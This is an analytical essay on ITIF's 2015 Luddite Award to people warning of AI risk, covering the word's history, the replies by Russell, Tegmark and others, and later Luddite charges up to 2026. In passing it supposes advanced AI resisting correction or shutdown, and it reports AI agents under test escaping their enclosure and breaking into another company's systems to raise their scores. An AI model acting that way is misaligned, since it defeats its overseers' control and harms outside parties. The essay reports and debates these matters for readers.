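# The Luddite charge against people who warn about AI risk, from the 2015 ITIF award onward

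## What "Luddite" means and what AI risk concern claims

In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington, gave its annual Luddite Award to a group of people who had warned that artificial intelligence could end humanity. The award is named after the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines and sent threatening letters, mainly between 1811 and 1817, and ITIF meant it as a rebuke. The group included the physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the car maker Tesla. In the press release announcing the result, ITIF's president, Robert D. Atkinson, asked whether either man was personally a Luddite, answered "No, of course not," and called them pioneers of science and technology (ITIF, 2016). According to ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, the main award for 2014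 had gone to the American states that barred Tesla from selling cars directly to customers.

A Luddite award can go to people who are not Luddites without contradiction. Atkinson complained that the two men had given "aid and comfort" to a wider hostility to technology, whatever they felt about technology themselves. The word also has at least four senses in current use, so the same person can be a Luddite in one sense but not in the others. Whether the charge is fair depends on which sense the accuser means and on what people who warn about AI claim.

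### Four senses of one word

In the historical sense, the Luddites were the original machine-breakers, none of whom is alive today. *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) describes them as artisans, mostly skilled textile workers from the English Midlands and North. They attacked machines that employers were using to push down wages and turn out inferior goods. A framework knitter who smashed a wide knitting frame in the village of Arnold in March 1811 was a Luddite in this sense, but he earned his living at a knitting machine, so he is a poor example of someone who hates machines.

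In the general sense, a Luddite is anyone who opposes technology itself. The American Heritage Dictionary's entry *Luddite* (2022) defines the word as "One who opposes technical or technological change." Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, fits this sense because he wanted industrial civilisation to collapse. McKusick's book review *Steven E. Jones. Against Technology* (2007) lists him among modern self-declared Luddites.

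"Luddite" can also describe someone who opposes one technology, or one use of it, while favouring most others. This can be called selective opposition. ITIF's ten nominees for 2015 included the states and localities that had banned red light cameras, yet a legislator who votes for such a ban may drive an electric car and want more money for cancer drugs. Dictionaries do not separate this sense from the general one, since "opposes technological change" could mean all such change or some of it. Much of the quarrel over AI involves this ambiguity. Nearly everyone opposes some technology, such as nerve gas, so calling someone a Luddite in the selective sense is not a criticism until the accuser has shown that the technology in question is a good one.

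In its mildest sense, "Luddite" means someone who struggles with gadgets. Fortune (2023) gives the example of somebody who cannot work out how to send emojis and says "I'm such a Luddite." That person may still welcome new medicines, new machines and better AI.

Some uses fall between these. Northrop Frye, the Canadian literary critic, admitted in 1984 to being "still a Luddite in regard to computers", which could describe his own habits or his opinion of computers. Others apply the word to caution without opposition. Monash Lens' *I’m a Luddite. You should be one, too* (2021) quotes the consulting firm Accenture, which warned in a report on AI in healthcare that too much caution creates "a luddite culture" of following the herd. But a hospital that waits for another trial before buying a diagnostic system has not yet opposed anything. The accuser has evidence of caution, or of opposition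 to one product, but the listener hears a charge of opposing technology in general, with a suggestion of machine-breaking.

### From Ned Ludd to a term of abuse

The machine-breakers acted in the name of Ned Ludd, who probably never existed. According to legend, he was a Leicestershire workman who smashed his stocking frame around 1779. English hosiery workers had used this hand-operated knitting machine since about 1589. The Wordorigins entry *Luddite* (2025) cites *The Times* of 16 December 1811 as the earliest printed reference found. The newspaper reported that a workman, John Ingham, faced trial over a threatening letter to a lace manufacturer signed "Ned Lud and Co." The word "Luddites" appeared in the same newspaper on 30 January 1812, in a report of frame-breaking at Ruddington, but Merriam-Webster's *Luddite* dates the word's first use to 1811.

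Sources differ on whether the workers called themselves Luddites. National Geographic's *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally* says they did. The novelist Thomas Pynchon, in *Is It O.K. to Be a Luddite?* (1984), found it unclear, though both friends and enemies used the term. Binfield, who edited the workers' letters, told NPR's *Get with the times* in 2026 that the word began among them, either as a name they gave themselves or as a term of praise, and that the authorities then took it up. The workers certainly signed with Ludd's name, and *Against Technology* (Jones, 2006), a history of the idea of the Luddites rather than of the riots, treats the invented leader as their deliberate creation.

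Retellings had turned Ludd from a man with a grievance into a lunatic well before "Luddite" became an all-purpose insult. In the version a Nottingham newspaper printed in 1811, as Binfield summarised it for NPR, the young man's master expected too much of him, so he fetched a hammer and broke the frame. A pamphlet of 1813 has him "avenging himself" on an employer. Pynchon noted that the "fit of insane rage" repeated in later reference books is third-hand and dates from at least 68 years after the supposed event. By 1913, Webster's Revised Unabridged Dictionary described Ludd as "half-witted" in its entry for *Luddite*.

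That second change came late. Webster's of 1913 gives only the historical sense, and the word was rare for more than a century. The Wordorigins entry traces the shift to 1947, when the *Houston Chronicle* printed an article by George Sokolsky about atomic energy. "I'm not suggesting that we assume a Luddite attitude toward atomic energy", Sokolsky wrote, before asking for more regard for the social consequences of new devices. The earliest modern use it records therefore comes from a man urging caution about a technology that could destroy cities and trying to head off the charge of being a Luddite. The entry also reports that the word became 300 times more frequent between 1960 and 2000 in Google's database of scanned books, but warns that the database is full of errors, so the rise is more certain than its size. It attributes the rise partly to the arrival of computers and partly to the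 broader meaning, which gave people more occasions to use the word.

C. P. Snow, an English novelist and scientist, did much to establish the broader meaning. In a 1959 lecture, excerpted in the University of Bath's *Intellectuals as natural luddites* (2019), he said that intellectuals, especially literary ones, "are natural Luddites" who had never tried to understand the industrial revolution, much less accept it. His objection was moral. He considered industrialisation "the only hope of the poor" and had no respect for comfortable people who would impose their distaste for it on those who were not free to choose. Most people who later used the word as an insult left out this argument, though it applies to any proposal to slow a useful technology, because some people go without the benefits in the meantime.

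By the 1980s the label had lost almost all connection to the original Luddites. Donnelly (1986), in *Luddites Past and Present*, collected examples: a Toronto newspaper had called the British miners' leader Arthur Scargill a "Pithead Luddite", an American science magazine had applied "the new Luddites" to opponents of genetic engineering who used lawsuits against it, and a publishing executive worried about illegal photocopying had insisted that his trade was "not trying to be luddite at all". Donnelly concluded that the word had become "a non-specific term of opprobrium" and wanted historians to use it only for the events of 1811 to 1817. Binfield goes further and calls its use as an epithet erroneous. That is fair as history, but it is a weaker defence against the modern charge than it seems, because words mean what people now use them to mean. If someone really does oppose all new technology,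 it doesn't help their case that the croppers of Yorkshire (workers who sheared the surface of woollen cloth by hand) had better reasons.

"Neo-Luddite" was in print by November 1984, when Harper's Magazine published *A Neo-Luddite Plea*. In 1990 some critics of technology adopted the name for themselves. The psychologist Chellis Glendinning published her *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* that March, according to the date in The Anarchist Library's *The Neo-Luddites*. Its first principle is that neo-Luddites "are not anti-technology", but its programme calls for dismantling nuclear, chemical, genetic engineering, electromagnetic and computer technologies, as well as television. It accepts solar, wind and water power and organic methods in farming and medicine, so it doesn't reject all technology, but a reader could understandably call it Luddite in the general sense.

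The neo-Luddites' claim to descend from the Luddites of 1811 is weak. Scott (2007), another review of Jones's book, reports that he found the two groups shared radical anticapitalism and skill with the media but differed in class, philosophy, practice and even their idea of who the enemy is. ITIF (2015) uses "neo-Luddite" as a name for its opponents, people who "no longer wield sledgehammers" and spread bad ideas instead. Few of those on its list would have accepted the name. Some people, however, have reclaimed "Luddite" as a compliment. The technology journalist Brian Merchant, who calls himself a Luddite, told NPR that true Luddites oppose the use of technology to exploit people. He uses the word for a view about power in the workplace, and someone who shares that view may have no opinion about human extinction.

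### The argument for AI risk

AI risk concern is the view that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster, and that the risk calls for action now.

1. AI systems may come to exceed human ability. The name for a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field is superintelligence.
2. The goals of such a system may not match the goals its makers intended. Developers do not write out a modern system's aims line by line. They train it, adjusting it until its outputs look right, and good results in training are compatible with bad ones in situations that training never covered. Malice and consciousness play no part in this. Staying in operation and gaining resources are useful for almost any long-term goal, so a capable system with a slightly wrong goal might resist correction.
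3. The mistake may not be reversible. People usually make technology safe by letting it fail: a boiler bursts, engineers redesign the valve, and the next boiler is better. That method needs survivors who are still in a position to change the design. If the failed system can outmanoeuvre the people trying to switch it off, there may be no second attempt.

A critic can dispute any of these steps. Superintelligence may be impossible, or so distant that work on it now is wasted. Training may produce goals that are good enough, or faults may show up early, in weak systems, while they are still easy to fix. Humans may also keep enough control over factories, power supplies and weapons to recover from a bad failure. People who accept the argument disagree about how likely the disaster is, and the word "may" in each step can mean anything from a remote chance to near certainty. Some think even a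 remote chance is enough to justify concern, given what is at stake.

The argument starts from an unusually high estimate of what engineers can achieve and contains no premise about technology in general, so someone can accept it and also want more rockets, vaccines and nuclear power stations. If "Luddite" means someone who wants to hold back a single new technology, the label fits a person who concludes that governments should halt the development of superintelligence. It may not fit a person who concludes only that laboratories should spend more on safety research. Atkinson himself granted that hardly anyone had invested as much as Musk in advancing AI research, including research to make AI safe.

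### Fear of catastrophe and fear for jobs

People are called Luddites for worrying about quite different things, such as lost jobs, machine-made art, privacy and the electricity that data centres use. In 2026 the investor David Friedberg, an adviser to the White House, said on a podcast that "The idea that AI is going to destroy jobs is a Luddite idea", as NPR reported. Merriam-Webster's sample sentence for "Luddite" is also about automation destroying jobs. Of all the modern worries, the fear of job losses is closest to the concerns of the Luddites of 1811, who were defending wages and trades.

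The claim that AI will cause mass unemployment can be true without the claim that it threatens human survival, and vice versa. AI could create more jobs than it removes for thirty years and then end in disaster, or it could put millions out of work without threatening the species. Some people hold both fears, and some who fear for jobs regard talk of extinction as a distraction from job losses.

The evidence about job losses also differs from the evidence about extinction. Job losses show up in employment and wage figures as they happen, and two centuries of mechanisation provide cases to compare. Some people gain as others lose, and a government can tax the gainers to compensate the losers. Human extinction would benefit no one and leave no one to collect statistics, and there is no past example of a machine more capable than its makers. The finding that power looms made England richer is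 therefore useful for thinking about AI and employment, but of rather little use for thinking about superintelligence.

In its press release, ITIF conflates Luddism with concern about AI risk. It responds to people who feared for humanity's survival by saying that faster AI development would raise productivity, create jobs and lift wages. Even if it did, the warning could still be right. Atkinson also complains that doomsday talk frightens policymakers and the public away from supporting AI research. That complaint addresses the warning more directly, because it is about harm the warning itself could cause.

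### What each kind of evidence can settle

The charge raises several questions that need different evidence. ITIF's documents and the replies to them show what the think tank accused people of. The public record since 2016 shows who has used the word against whom, and in which sense. The machine-breakers' letters, petitions and trial papers are evidence of what they wanted, and economic history bears on whether they misjudged what the machines would do to them. What Musk, Hawking and others among the accused have built, praised and proposed is evidence of whether they oppose technology in general. Surveys can show whether members of the public who worry about AI also tend to dislike other inventions. Even if people who warn about AI do resemble the Luddites, this evidence cannot settle whether that is a reason to disbelieve their warnings, which depends on whether the analogy is a sound argument.

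## The award documents of 2015 and 2016 and the replies to them

ITIF complained about "neo-Luddites" before it took any interest in AI risk. In *Revenge of the Luddites*, Atkinson and Ezell (2013) blamed a growing neo-Luddite movement for keeping American innovation below its potential. When ITIF (2015) named the nominees for its first Luddite Award, the nominee closest to AI was "the media and pundits" who claimed that robots were killing jobs. None of the nominees had warned about human extinction, but six months later ITIF invited some people who had.

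### The panel of June 2015

On 30 June 2015 ITIF held a public discussion in Washington titled *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* In the announcement, ITIF listed three recent films with digital villains and asked whether the sky was really falling. Two of the five speakers, Stuart Russell and Nate Soares, thought the danger serious. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had co-written the standard textbook on AI. Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep advanced AI from ending in disaster. The other speakers were the computer scientist Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University, the roboticist Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech, and Atkinson.

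Soares told the audience that "The call to action is not, 'Stop doing AI'", according to FedScoop's news report *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* He objected that the field was putting thousands of person-years and billions of dollars a year into making machines more capable, and very little time into making them conform to human goals. Russell compared AI to nuclear weapons and climate change, two problems that innovation had created and that become irreversible past some point. Arkin called AI researchers "an arrogant crew" who needed outside help, but he suggested only that applicants for government research grants explain the social implications of their work, with no ethics panel reviewing what they wrote.

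Veloso, the sceptic, did not expect machines to combine abilities such as language and planning, and she pointed out that even a hair dryer carries some risk. But she wanted more money for research on building protections into future AI.

ITIF's summary of the event, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, reports that Atkinson agreed work should be happening now to build safety precautions into AI, but said that dwelling on "doomsday scenarios" could dry up research funds or start a backlash that halted progress. FedScoop reported that he also accused some of the panelists of advocating Luddism, which ITIF's summary omits. Neither account reports any panelist asking anyone to stop or slow AI research.

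The speakers agreed on safety work, but only in weak terms. ITIF wrote that they generally agreed that researchers "should consider" efforts to make machines perform as designed, which hardly anyone could object to. Still, Atkinson had accepted the main practical request of the people he would nominate for an award six months later, though he objected to how they talked.

### Ten nominees and a vote

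On 21 December 2015 ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees for its second award and opened an online poll. Two of the ten were about AI. One was "alarmists" who were "touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", with Musk and Hawking as the examples. The other was the campaign to ban "killer robots", meaning weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. ITIF named Hawking again for this one, along with the linguist Noam Chomsky.

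The other eight had little in common. Some American states had limited automatic licence plate readers, and others had banned red light cameras. Governments in Europe, China and elsewhere had favoured taxi drivers over car-sharing passengers. The American paper industry had opposed electronic labels. California's governor had vetoed radio tags in driving licences, Wyoming had "effectively" outlawed citizen science, and the Federal Communications Commission had, in ITIF's view, limited innovation in broadband. The Center for Food Safety had fought genetically modified food.

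The press sometimes confused the two AI entries. Inverse's *Tech Think Tank Gives Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking Annual Luddite Award* added Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak to the winners and traced the award to a July 2015 open letter about autonomous weapons, but that letter concerned the other AI nomination. Gizmodo linked the "apocalypse" entry to an earlier letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories of that letter wanted oversight that would secure AI's benefits to society.

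The campaign to ban autonomous weapons is an attempt to hold back a technology, so the selective sense of "Luddite" fits it. Gizmodo quoted Atkinson arguing against the ban on the grounds that robots would spare soldiers' lives and might be programmed to attack only known enemy combatants, which could reduce civilian deaths. Gizmodo's writer doubted that machines could tell combatants from civilians and expected any enemy to build the same weapons. Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, replied that biologists and chemists had supported the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and that both fields had continued to flourish. This dispute is separate from the question of whether a future AI system might escape human control, and someone could reject the ban while taking that danger seriously.

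On 19 January 2016, ITIF announced that the AI alarmists had come first with 27 percent of the vote. For the first award, ITIF (2015) had reported 34 percent for the states that had barred Tesla's direct sales, 27 percent for the National Rifle Association for opposing "smart guns", and 15 percent for a group that campaigned against smart electricity meters. Within a year, ITIF had gone from defending Musk's car company against Luddites to listing Musk among the people who helped them. The two positions need not conflict, since a person can sell electric cars against official resistance and also say things about AI that do harm.

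ITIF's two announcements gave only percentages, not the number of votes. Even a large turnout wouldn't have made the poll a survey of public opinion, because the voters selected themselves, and many had presumably come from ITIF's own pages or from news stories about Musk. ITIF had also picked the ten candidates and asked which was worst, so voters couldn't say that the AI entry didn't belong on the list. That entry won with 27 percent of the votes, so the poll doesn't show that most participants thought warnings about AI were the year's worst case of Luddism, let alone that the public regarded them as Luddism at all.

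### ITIF's definition and its argument

ITIF defined a Luddite as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies", according to Price's Guardian article *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'*, which quotes the nominee report at length. The word "seeks" makes the definition depend on a person's aims, so it excludes anyone whose words slow a technology unintentionally.

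Atkinson's case against the alarmists can be put in four premises, taken from that report and from his remarks when he announced the result.

1. Machines that could take over the world are a long way off, "more like a century than a decade", so it is premature to worry about them.
2. Doomsday talk frightens the public and policymakers.
3. Frightened people support less AI research, or pay only for research on controlling AI.
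4. With less research, society loses the benefits that AI would have brought.

Atkinson concluded that the alarmists did harm, whatever they intended. Only his first premise suggests that they were wrong, and even there he disputed how soon the danger would come more than whether it was possible. He conceded that it was open to debate whether AI would "ever develop full autonomy".

### "More like a century than a decade"

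Atkinson said it was not open to debate that this future was far off. He cited IBM's Watson, a question-answering system, and the Nest thermostat as examples of the state of AI, and said that anyone who expected such devices to take over the world misunderstood them. Three days after the nominations, Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* that scientific questions should be debatable by definition, and that surveys of AI researchers had produced estimates from "never" to "not very far off". The speakers at Atkinson's own event in June had also disagreed on the date, with estimates that ITIF put at 5 to 150 years. Atkinson was entitled to favor the far end of that range, but he had no grounds for calling the question settled.

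The larger problem is the inference that work on a far-off danger is premature. When to start depends on how long the remedy takes as well as on when the danger arrives. If the remedy takes forty years and the danger is fifty years away, work must start within ten years. Russell and Tegmark argued that the hardest questions about controlling AI might take decades to answer. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) later gave the example of an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, and said that nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on it. He also noted that Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* Atkinson had singled out, explicitly did not claim that a breakthrough was near.

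Atkinson could have made a better argument for waiting. An asteroid in 2069 will obey the same physics as one today, but nobody in 2015 knew what an advanced AI system would look like, so safety research might be wasted on the wrong kind of machine. Russell and Tegmark complained that he gave no supporting argument at all for calling the research unnecessary. Even the better argument supports only a modest conclusion, because the sums were small. Musk had put $10 million into research on keeping AI beneficial, and the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, had added $15 million. Some waste on that scale is worth accepting for a chance of having answers in time.

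Nearly eleven years have passed, and superintelligence has not arrived. Atkinson was right that it was more than a decade away, and the panel's lowest estimate, five years, was wrong. But this is only weak evidence for the estimate of a century. If one forecaster in 2015 expected a fifty-fifty chance of superintelligence within 100 years and another expected the same chance within 20, and both assumed a constant annual chance, the first would have put the chance of no superintelligence by now at about 93 percent and the second at about 68 percent. Its absence therefore favours the first forecaster by about 1.4 to 1, which should barely change the view of anyone who started out undecided.

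Progress in AI since 2015 counts against the confidence expressed that year. Veloso doubted whether machines would combine language, planning and other skills. Single AI systems now hold conversations, write working software and carry out multi-step plans. They are not superintelligent, and they do some of these things unreliably. But a thermostat is no longer a sensible example of current AI, and anyone who put the danger a century away because machines could do only one thing at a time no longer has that reason.

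"Full autonomy" is also too vague to test properly. If Atkinson meant a machine able to defeat human attempts to control it, his forecast has held so far. If he meant a machine that works for long stretches with nobody directing each step, such software is already on sale.

### Whether alarm dries up funding

The second and third premises are a prediction about research funding. Atkinson wrote that continuing the campaign against AI "could potentially dry up funding for AI research", except for research on control. The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015) quotes his reason, that no legislator would want to be known as the "godfather" of the technology that destroyed the human race.

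This mechanism is plausible, because politicians do avoid causes that might embarrass them, and in 2015 a good deal of basic AI research depended on public grants. But Russell and Tegmark wrote that the AI field had received more investment than ever before during the two years in which the debate had heated up. That investment included a billion dollars pledged to OpenAI, a new non-profit laboratory. They thought this pledge was arguably the largest AI funding initiative in history. Musk was one of OpenAI's main backers, and both Gizmodo and the Kurzweil Library noted that ITIF had left OpenAI out of its case against him.

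Funding did not dry up afterwards either. Microsoft alone put a billion dollars into OpenAI in 2019, as much as all the original backers together had promised in 2015, and investment across the industry has since grown far beyond that. The warnings also continued and grew louder, so Atkinson's forecast of what would happen if they continued was wrong.

He could answer that he had only said "could", and that investment might have grown even faster in a calmer atmosphere. Nobody can rule that out, because nobody can observe how much investment there would have been without the warnings. But the premise is then much weaker, because it is hard to call the supposed damage the worst blow to innovation of 2015 if it can't be seen in an enormous boom.

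The premise also leaves out an effect in the opposite direction. A warning that AI could become powerful enough to end humanity also implies that it could become extremely powerful, and investors may pay more attention to the power than to the danger. OpenAI is the clearest example. The risk researcher Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University wrote *If Elon Musk is a Luddite, count me in*, which TechCentral republished on 29 December 2015. He observed that Musk had responded to his own fears by launching an AI laboratory, "in effect, accelerating the development of AI". Maynard rightly thought this called the Luddite label into question. It also gives people who share Musk's fears a reason to be unhappy with him, but for speeding AI up, whereas ITIF criticized him for holding it back.

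In *Human Compatible*, Russell recalls Atkinson making the funding argument in a debate in 2015 and reduces it to a rule against mentioning the risks because that would be bad for funding. He replies that if everyone kept this rule, no one would pay for research on reducing the risks, and no one would have a reason to do it. This is a fair criticism of the written argument but a little unfair to Atkinson, who had said in June that safety work should go ahead. He thought specialists should do it without frightening people. That may not have been workable, since someone has to persuade a government or a donor to pay for the specialists, and it is hard to do that without saying what might go wrong.

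### Warnings and the benefits of AI

The fourth premise is the easiest to grant. If research stopped, people would go without whatever it would have produced, and some could die as a result. The replies mostly accept this and argue about what threatens the benefits.

Russell and Tegmark thought that failures threatened AI research more than warnings did. They suggested that accidents like the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when American share prices suddenly collapsed and recovered in an episode involving automated trading, could shake public confidence in AI and slow research. They wrote that their movement's goal was "not to slow down AI research, but to ensure its continuation". That described the movement's aims in 2015 better than its aims in 2023, when Tegmark's institute called for a pause on the largest AI systems. But ITIF was judging the conduct of 2015, when they wanted AI research to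 continue and were not seeking to hold it back, so they did not fit ITIF's definition of Luddites.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article adapted from his book, Russell used nuclear power to develop the point. He wrote that the net nuclear capacity added each year between 1991 and 2010 was about a tenth of the level just before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. On this view, a more careful industry would have kept more of its benefits. But ITIF could use the same example. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, which Russell also lists, did far less physical harm than Chernobyl, and many supporters of nuclear power think that exaggerated fear did as much as the accidents to stop new plants. The history of nuclear power supports both Russell's claim that accidents damage an industry and Atkinson's claim that fear does, but it doesn't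 show how much each was to blame.

Maynard's defence of the accused was broader. He wanted what he called responsible innovation, which means asking early what a technology might do to people and changing course before it does damage. His main evidence was *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a European Environment Agency report on products such as asbestos and PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals. People had overlooked or ignored early warnings about these products, which went on to damage lives and environments. He also mentioned the scientific academies that met in December 2015 to discuss editing human genes. The organisers said it would be irresponsible to edit genes that children inherit until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Maynard asked whether these were neo-Luddites "or simply responsible scientists".

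The gene-editing example is the stronger one. Scientists at the front of a field asked for a delay in one use of it, and few people would call them enemies of biology. The asbestos example shows that ignoring a warning can be disastrous. But a list of warnings that turned out to be right can't show how often warnings are wrong, so it doesn't answer ITIF's complaint that some are wrong and harmful. To judge whether the AI warning is right, one has to examine the argument for it, and Maynard's essay, which is about innovation in general, hardly discusses that argument.

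### "Aid and comfort"

Several of the replies rely on the achievements of the accused. Russell and Tegmark wrote that if Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, Bill Gates and Musk are Luddites, "then the word has lost its meaning". Turing and Wiener, founders of modern computing and control theory, had warned that machines might escape human control. ITIF had not mentioned either of them, but Russell and Tegmark included them "by implication", assuming that ITIF would condemn anyone who gave such a warning.

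This reply answered the December nominations well but ITIF's January position poorly, because by then Atkinson had conceded that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite. In a CNET interview that ITIF excerpted, he went further and called Musk "the antithesis of a Luddite". Russell nevertheless repeated the list of names in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he calls the award's definition of "Luddite" odd for including Turing, Wiener, Gates, Musk and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. He does not mention Atkinson's concession.

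The remaining charge is that the people warning about AI gave "aid and comfort" to Luddites. The American constitution uses that phrase for helping the country's enemies, so it suggests something graver than carelessness. To support the charge, ITIF would have to show that a hostile movement existed, that the AI warnings strengthened it, and that this harm outweighed whatever good the warnings did. ITIF argued the first point at length, supported the second with films and a general impression of the public mood, and did not attempt the third.

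Without the third step, the charge would apply to almost any honest warning. If a doctor finds that a vaccine has a rare side effect and publishes the result, campaigners against all vaccines will quote her for years. She has literally given them aid and comfort, but few people would say that she should have kept quiet, since doctors need to know about the side effect. They would judge her differently if the side effect were imaginary. So whether ITIF's accusation is fair depends on whether the warnings about AI were reasonable, which is the question the accusation was supposed to let ITIF avoid.

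Atkinson also fell back on a complaint about tone. He told CNET that it was "not inappropriate" to say that AI should be developed safely, but that "their tone scares people". He had some basis for this. Musk had spoken of "summoning the demon", and Russell grants in the book that there are valid questions about how to describe the risks to the media. But the complaint fits Musk much better than it fits Soares, who had said "It's not doom" on ITIF's own stage. The prize was also a strange way to ask for calmer language, since it was named after people who smashed machinery.

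### What kind of thing the award was

Zachary Loeb, a librarian and writer, had objected to the awards before AI risk came into them. *Warding Off General Ludd*, his review of the report on the first nominees, quotes the report's claim that a "general longing for a simpler life from the past", with fewer electronics and chemicals, lies behind "all ideological Ludditism". This claim about motives fits the nominees badly. The National Rifle Association was not longing for a life with fewer machines. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which made the list for opposing health IT, campaigns for people's rights online, and Loeb suspected that nobody had ever accused it of Luddism before.

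Loeb thought that the real target was regulation. He argued that ITIF opposed any attempt by a government or a public interest group to regulate technology, and found it safer to insult Luddites than to say so. The lists partly support him. Five of the ten nominees for 2014 and six of the ten for 2015 were governments or legislatures, and Free Press, another 2014 nominee, was listed for lobbying for broadband rules. His explanation works less well for the winners of 2015. The letter behind their nomination included a call for oversight, but in January ITIF complained about fear and lost research funding, and named no rule that it wanted to prevent. It was objecting to what the winners had said about the future, as it had with the pundits who said that robots were killing jobs.

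Loeb also questioned ITIF's starting point, that technological innovation is the wellspring of human progress. He accepted innovation as one good among several, but wrote that ITIF treated it as the only one and never asked who gained or who lost. This is too strong, because ITIF valued innovation for bringing higher living standards, better health and a cleaner environment, which most people would recognise as goods. But it did not consider that an innovation might reduce them. Lewis Perelman, who had written on innovation for a US Commerce Department workshop, made that objection in February 2016, in the essay that ACM Ubiquity reposted the following month. He argued that if innovation is good whatever it does, then terrorist and criminal networks are among the world's leading innovators.

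Perelman wrote mainly about the practice of giving insulting prizes. From 1975 to 1988 the American senator William Proxmire gave a monthly "Golden Fleece" award for wasteful public spending, often to scientific research. The ACM Ubiquity text cites Ed Catmull, a co-founder of the film studio Pixar, who believed that the awards made researchers afraid of public humiliation and less willing to take risks. Perelman found it ironic that a think tank devoted to innovation had copied a practice that many people blamed for discouraging it. He guessed that ITIF might have done so to please the technology companies that, by his account, provided most of its money.

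He thought fears about vaccines and genetically modified crops were unsupported or bogus, and he sympathised with ITIF's impatience at them. But he argued that a critic should point out the errors in a bad warning rather than label it, since a good warning can be labelled just as easily. He also expected insults to provoke more insults, and imagined an opposing group giving "Frankenstein Awards" to careless enthusiasts.

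The comparison with Proxmire is limited because a senator could threaten a scientist's grant, while ITIF could only embarrass people. Musk and Hawking were not at risk of losing their careers over the award. A young researcher deciding whether to work on AI safety had more to fear from being thought a crank. But Perelman wrote that the awards had attracted little attention, so they probably had little effect even on such researchers.

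## The public record of Luddite accusations from 2016 to 2026

Since January 2016, critics have called people who warn about AI risk "doomers", "alarmists" and would-be monopolists. These accusations differ from the charge of being a Luddite. Someone who expects AI to end in disaster may like every other invention, and a company that lobbies for rules its smaller rivals can't afford to follow presumably plans to sell a lot of AI. This section therefore counts an accusation as a Luddite charge only if it applies the word "Luddite" or "neo-Luddite" to people worried about AI or to their ideas. Four such uses after ITIF's award have a known speaker and a clear target.

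| Date | Speaker and place | Target | Sense of the word | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July 2020 | Robert Atkinson, on ITIF's website | Signers of a letter to EU policymakers | General, by comparison with self-declared neo-Luddites | None known |
| 15 September 2025 | Peter Thiel, lecture in San Francisco | Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky | General ("all science") | Thunberg declined to comment; none known from Yudkowsky |
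| 18 December 2025 | Robert Atkinson, post on economic history | "Anti-corporate activists" | Selective | He named no activist |
| 2026 | David Friedberg, *All-In* podcast | The idea that AI will destroy jobs | Closest to the historical | He named nobody |

Four cases can show who chose the word "Luddite" and how its target changed, but not whether the word changes anyone's mind. They also can't show how common the charge is, because journalists cover billionaires' lectures and ignore most of what other people post online.

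### ITIF after the award

Less than five months after the award, ITIF (2016) published a report on five "myths" about AI: that it would destroy most jobs, make people stupid, end privacy, enable bias and abuse, and eventually exterminate humanity. Its summary did not use the word "Luddite" but described the critics as "driven by fear of technology, opportunism, or ignorance". This was harsher than in January, when Atkinson had called Musk and Hawking pioneers. ITIF left out the possibility that a critic, such as the textbook author Stuart Russell, had studied the subject and concluded that the danger was real.

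ITIF held that AI systems "are no different than shovels or tractors". That was a fair description of most AI in 2016, but it can't settle an argument about future systems that, unlike shovels, might resist attempts to switch them off. ITIF also reported Musk's remark about a demon with the condition that the danger arises especially if nobody designs systems that can remain under human control. With that condition, the remark is closer to a request for better engineering than to a rejection of AI.

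Russell and Max Tegmark ended their reply to the award nominations by asking ITIF to stop attacking scientists who made reasoned technical arguments. "This is not Luddism, but common sense," they wrote. By July 2020 Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, had released an open letter warning EU policymakers against calls to weaken regulation and play down AI's risks. Atkinson (2020) replied in *EU Policymakers Should Ignore AI Concern Trolls* that the signers' reasoning was as flawed as that of people "who proudly wear the mantle of a neo-Luddite".

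A concern troll pretends to share a cause in order to weaken it, so Atkinson was accusing the signers of hiding their opposition to AI as well as of being wrong. That accusation is nearly impossible to answer, because an accuser can treat a signer's criticism of AI as opposition and any praise as a disguise. Atkinson did propose a test of sincerity, saying that if the signers really believed AI was such a threat, they should ask governments to halt all funding of AI research at universities. Passing it would have meant taking a more Luddite position. But people who think a technology is dangerous often want more research on it, because they hope research will make it safe.

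Much of Atkinson's piece was about evidence, and he quoted two AI scientists, Gary Marcus and Pedro Domingos, on how little existing systems understood. He thought it extremely unlikely that such systems would come anywhere near intelligence in the foreseeable future, and plenty of researchers would have agreed with him in 2020. Six years later, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump slams AI critics after Anthropic CEO, OpenAI chief raise alarm*, AI agents under test at OpenAI found a weakness in their enclosure, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, for information that would raise their test scores. It is debatable whether this counts as intelligence in Atkinson's sense, but it would have badly surprised a policymaker who had relied on his forecast.

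Atkinson also argued that governments should clear the way for innovations that benefit society and "pose modest and not irreversible risks". People who fear extinction think the risk is neither modest nor reversible, so nobody can use this principle against them without first showing that they are wrong. On reversibility, he argued that the internet went largely unregulated for two decades and governments still had plenty of time to act. This is a reasonable argument about social media, which legislators can regulate late, but it doesn't address the worry about an AI system that resists correction.

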